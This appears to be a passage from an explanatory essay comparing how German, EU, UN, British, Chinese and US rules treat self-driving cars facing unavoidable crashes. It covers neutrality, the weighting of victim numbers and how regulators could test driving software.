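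### What became German law

Germany wrote some of these rules into law in 2021, in section 1e of its Road Traffic Act. Kirchmair translates the central provision, which requires a self-driving car to have an accident-avoidance system that:

- is designed to avoid and reduce harm;
- considers the importance of what is at stake when some harm is unavoidable, with human life as the highest priority;
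- gives no further weight to personal characteristics when every option endangers human life.

The section contains no ban on offsetting lives. It also contains no duty to save the larger group.

In its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), the federal government argued that rules for individual dilemmas would always leave gaps, whereas a general rule could set a framework for programming. That is a good reason not to legislate for every situation, but it doesn't explain why the Act has no rule on how the number of people at risk should count, because "save the larger group" and "never sacrifice one person to save others" are both general rules. The government also noted that any rule on dilemmas must respect human dignity and the right to life. Kirchmair suggests that lawmakers may have held back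 because the Ethics Commission was divided.

An ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), added technical detail in 2022. Parliament last amended it in May 2026. To avoid collisions, a car must detect the people, animals and objects around it, predict their movements and weigh the risks to everything the law protects. It must then carry out a manoeuvre that fits the result, such as braking or swerving. Much of this resembles the motion planner described in the first section, but the ordinance does not specify how much weight each risk gets.

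The ordinance also contains the "Mercedes rule". If the car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering people outside, it must not give those people's protection lower priority than the occupants'.

The Mercedes rule is weaker than the last sentence of the Commission's rule 9, which says that people involved in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who aren't. Suppose a car's brakes fail with four passengers on board. It can hit a wall, with an expected harm of 0.3 to each passenger, or steer onto the pavement and hit a pedestrian, with an expected harm of 0.8 to her. The pedestrian presumably counts as uninvolved, so the Commission's rule requires the car to hit the wall. The Mercedes rule only requires the car to give her as much weight as each passenger. A planner that weights all five people equally and minimises total expected harm would steer at her, because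 the total is 1.2 for the wall and 0.8 for the pavement.

Other parts of the ordinance leave it unclear whether the car may do that. The duty to avoid collisions covers emergency braking, and swerving if it endangers nobody else, so it does not require a car to swerve at one person to save three. But the car must also act on its weighing of risks. If that weighing may include the number of people on each path, the car might have to swerve after all.

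### Where German law gives numbers

The ordinance is more precise about ordinary driving. When someone else has the right of way, the car must stay more than three seconds from a possible impact, or the manufacturer must justify the exception. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, three seconds is about 42 m. The car must also recognise places that require a special speed, such as the road outside a school.

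Another limit caps acceleration at 2.4 m/s² in normal operation if passengers are standing or not wearing seat belts. It presumably covers braking too, since hard braking could throw people to the floor of a shuttle bus. But a bus braking at 2.4 m/s² from 30 km/h needs 14.5 m to stop, compared with 4.3 m at 8 m/s². If a child stepped out 10 m ahead and the bus immediately began braking at the lower rate, it would hit her at about 17 km/h.

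The ordinance allows harder braking depending on the danger to passengers and others, but doesn't set a limit on how many passengers may be bruised. The Mercedes rule may not help either, because it applies only when lives are in danger. A developer could face the choice of how hard to brake far more often than the choice between killing one person and killing three.

Approval is also a form of prevention. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and a second authority, usually a regional one, approves the area where it will operate. The second authority must check that the car won't endanger people significantly more than ordinary local traffic does. This is more lenient than the Commission's rule 2, which requires less harm than under human driving. The condition for the vehicle itself is much stricter. Its operation must not endanger anyone's life or limb, which no car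 could achieve if the wording is taken literally.

### The European Union's version

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets the requirements for approving fully automated vehicles in all member states. Under its Annex II, which Kirchmair quotes, a car must avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and minimise risks to its occupants and other road users. If danger to human life is unavoidable, the system must not weight people by personal characteristics, and it must not rank people outside the car below those inside.

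Unlike section 1e, Annex II also requires the car to take account of how vulnerable road users are. This could conflict with the ban on weighting by personal characteristics, since an eighty-year-old is more vulnerable than a thirty-year-old. The most plausible reading is that a planner may consider whether someone is on foot or on a bicycle, but not their age. The ban applies only once a risk to life is unavoidable. Until then, a car may slow down more for a child than for an adult.

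Annex II has no explicit rule on how the number of people at risk should affect what a car does. Kirchmair points out that the duty to minimise risks could include steering towards a smaller group to save a larger one, depending on how one interprets it. A developer could therefore cite this duty to justify a car that steers this way or one that does not.

The EU amended the regulation in March 2026 but did not change Annex II. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) mainly adds requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself with or without people inside. Before the amendment, approval under the EU's scheme for driverless vehicles covered at most 1,500 new registrations of each type a year. The EU is lifting this limit for valet parking first.

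The new parking rules show how far regulators can take prevention at low speed. The car may never exceed 30 km/h, and it must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path. Even 30 km/h would often be too fast to avoid a collision. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², the car needs about 6.8 m to stop from 30 km/h and 1.3 m from 10 km/h. A developer who takes the rule literally has to slow the car almost to walking pace wherever somebody could step out from behind a pillar.

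The manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Testers then place an object of that size behind curves, on ramps and in parking spaces. If the manufacturer chose an object the size of a standing child, the tests would show little about whether the system can detect and react to a sitting toddler. The authority that approves the system could close this gap, because it sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand further tests.

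### The careful human driver as a standard

The newest international rules rely on a comparison with human driving. In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). There are two versions, one for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals and one for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

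The first version is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July as draft Regulation 185. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, and only if no more than a fifth of those countries object within six months.

The draft global regulation on automated driving systems centrally required that a system be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Manufacturers have a lot of freedom in applying this. Under a proposed text for the official guidance, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they would be asked to explain how they define such a driver, but no single approach is presumed to be better than another.

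The careful-driver standard works well for familiar situations, because people broadly agree that a careful driver slows down near a school. It is much less useful in a dilemma, because it is hard to say whether a careful driver would kill one person to save several, and most drivers would have no time to decide.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles with two aims: self-driving cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The second aim resembles the German positive balance of risks. The Act itself has no rule for choosing between victims.

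China's science ministry published advisory ethical guidelines for driving automation in July 2025. China is also preparing a national regulation that is based on the UN draft but more detailed, its representative told a UN working party in January 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*). ISO 39003, a voluntary international standard from 2023, covers ethical questions that designers should consider but doesn't prescribe what the car should do.

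### The United States

In 2023, Kirchmair found no federal or state rule on dilemmas in the United States. Arizona's 2021 law was typical. It required cars without a human driver to obey traffic law and to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop, if the driving system failed. It also required the company to give the state a plan for how police and other officers should deal with its cars. These requirements concern preventing emergencies or dealing with them afterwards. None of them would forbid a developer to rank people by age, although other laws might.

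States are still adding rules. Chenoweth (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, reports that driverless trucks have faced public wariness and lawsuits as companies move from testing to regular use.

The US federal government has traditionally regulated vehicles and left drivers to the states, a division that makes less sense when the vehicle drives itself. In July 2026 it was working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). In September it announced a national strategy that includes the first safety standards for the competency of automated vehicles (US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*).

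According to the agenda of planned rules on the Office of Management and Budget's website, NHTSA, the road safety regulator, would first ask for public comment on how to assess automated driving. It expects to choose driving skills that it can check with objective, practicable and repeatable tests. Such tests suit braking and giving way better than moral choices, though a regulator could run a simulated dilemma repeatedly.

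The administration is also removing requirements. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports a proposal to allow highly automated cars without brake pedals. This need not make them less safe, since a brake pedal is little use in a car with no human driver.

The table compares the texts that deal most directly with the three principles, with Arizona's law for contrast.

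| Text | Binding? | Prevention | Harm avoidance | Neutrality | Numbers of victims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German Ethics Commission, 2017 | No | Keep critical situations from arising | Human life before animals and property | No distinction by personal features | No offsetting, but programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable |
| German Road Traffic Act, section 1e, 2021 | Yes | Avoid harm and follow traffic rules | Reduce harm, with human life first | No weight to personal characteristics | No rule |
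| German ordinance, 2022 | Yes | Avoid collisions and adapt speed to the place | Weigh the risks to everything the law protects | Outsiders not below occupants | No rule |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, Annex II | Yes | Avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions | Minimise risks to occupants and others | No weight to personal characteristics, and outsiders not below occupants | No explicit rule |
| Arizona's law, 2021 | Yes | Obey traffic law and stop safely after a failure | No separate rule | No rule | No rule |

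### Whether the law should settle dilemmas

In rule 8, the Commission argues that a court's judgment of a driver after a crash cannot readily be turned into a general instruction. This is the best-known official argument for leaving dilemmas open.

The Commission's argument is convincing when applied to excuses. A driver who panics may deserve leniency, but it would make no sense to program a car to behave as if it had panicked. The argument is less convincing as a reason to have no general rules for dilemmas, because the Commission wrote some itself, such as its ban on considering age in any unavoidable crash. If lawmakers can settle that in advance, they could also settle whether the number of people harmed should matter.

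The Commission also worried that if the state prescribed the "correct" response to a life-or-death emergency, it would be acting paternalistically, and the people in the car would no longer decide about their own lives. But they lose that choice in any car without a driver. If a company writes the rule instead, it makes the same decision for them, and it isn't accountable to voters as a government is.

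Kirchmair's main objection is that a law without a rule on numbers leaves the decision to private companies. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, states have a duty to protect life. He argues that this duty makes every option a choice that the state must justify:

- If it requires cars to save the larger group, it shares responsibility for the deaths in the smaller one.
- If it forbids this, it lets more people die than necessary.
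- If it does neither, companies decide.

In his view, the Convention probably neither requires nor forbids counting lives, and only a ruling by the European Court of Human Rights could make this clear. Countries might therefore be free to choose differently. Austria's constitution, for example, unlike Germany's, does not explicitly guarantee human dignity. Even so, the legal scholar Iris Eisenberger rejects programming a car to kill the fewest people, though other Austrian scholars disagree.

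Kirchmair is right that section 1e allows very different designs. Suppose three companies sell cars in Germany. When a crash is unavoidable, the first company's cars brake in lane, the second's steer towards the smaller group, and the third's choose at random. All three ignore personal characteristics and treat passengers and pedestrians alike, so each company could claim to comply with the Act.

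But companies have less freedom in practice than this suggests. Most German legal scholars think the constitution forbids offsetting one life against another, so a cautious company would probably avoid programming its cars to steer at a bystander even without an explicit ban. If a company did program its cars to do so and someone died, a court might decide that it had broken the law. The Act therefore leaves the decision first to companies and later to judges. Although parliament never voted for such a rule, fear of liability might push every company towards braking in lane.

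Lawmakers still have good reasons to legislate cautiously. A detailed rule would apply in every car, including those whose software miscounts the people ahead. If the rule caused needless deaths, changing it could take years, while a company can update its software in weeks. Dilemmas are also rare, so lawmakers will have little evidence about how well a rule works.

These are mainly reasons to keep the rule short. Parliament could decide whether a car may steer at somebody who was not in danger without specifying how sure the software must be before it swerves. Kirchmair, however, argues that a law for software has to contain numbers, because a planner cannot interpret a phrase like "reduce harm" as a person would. He is right about the planner, but its developers can interpret the phrase, and a regulator can then examine the numbers they chose.

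If parliament could not agree even on a short rule, it could require each developer to publish what its cars do when every path harms someone. The Commission's rule 12 supports this by calling for guidance on programming that is as transparent as possible and open to review by an independent body. Companies would still make the first decision, but the public could see it and object before anyone died. Kirchmair expects manufacturers to avoid the subject unless the law forces them not to, because no answer will help them sell cars.

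### What a regulator could check

German law gives the Federal Motor Transport Authority strong powers to check whether self-driving cars follow the rules. Manufacturers must give it access to their software and algorithms on request. They also need its approval before putting any change to an approved vehicle into use, which presumably includes changes to the driving software. The authority can suspend a permit while it investigates, and must withdraw it if the manufacturer has falsified test results or held back important data.

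If the planner has an explicit cost function, the regulator could start by checking whether it takes age into account or gives extra weight to passengers. With a learned system, the regulator would have to rely on simulated crashes.

To test the Mercedes rule, the regulator could create 1,000 scenes in which the expected harm to a passenger on one path equals the expected harm to a pedestrian on the other. A car that chose at random would almost always protect the passenger between 450 and 550 times. A car that protected the passenger 900 times would seem to favour passengers.

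If the pedestrian is usually straight ahead, a car that always brakes in its lane might get the same result as a car designed to favour passengers. The regulator could therefore put the pedestrian ahead in half of the scenes, and a boulder ahead with the pedestrian beside the road in the other half. A car that always stayed in its lane would then protect the passengers and the pedestrian about equally often, while a car designed to favour passengers would still protect its passengers nearly every time.

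Two more scenes would show whether the number of people affects what the software does. In the first, three people are ahead of the car and one is to the side. In the second, one is ahead and three are to the side. A car that stays in its lane hits whoever is ahead, while a car that minimises deaths hits the one person in both scenes. The regulator could run this test and publish the result even if the law had no rule on whether the number of people should matter.

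The effect of personal characteristics is harder to test, because replacing an adult with a child also changes how fast the person may move and how early the sensors detect them. The regulator would have to keep the predicted movements and injuries the same and change only the age.

Simulations can also be wrong. Under the UN rules, they are one kind of evidence alongside track tests and real-road driving. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, says authorities would judge whether a simulation was suitable and could demand audits, demonstrations or further tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' record of a UN meeting in March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on manufacturers' safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This suits a fast-changing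 technology, but it means that much of the evidence comes from the company being examined. The EU also requires manufacturers to document that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. A recital to the 2022 regulation on EUR-Lex explains that performance tests alone cannot cover systems this complex.

Prevention is the easiest principle to check, because every trip provides evidence. A regulator could use driving records to see how often a car came within three seconds of somebody with the right of way, or how fast it passed a school at drop-off time.

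The records kept after a crash may not be enough to show whether the car could have taken another path. The German bill lists 13 kinds of data that the vehicle's keeper must store after events such as crashes, near-crashes and unplanned swerves. They include position, speed, acceleration and the software version. The list doesn't include the people the car detected or the paths it rejected, which an investigator would need to know.
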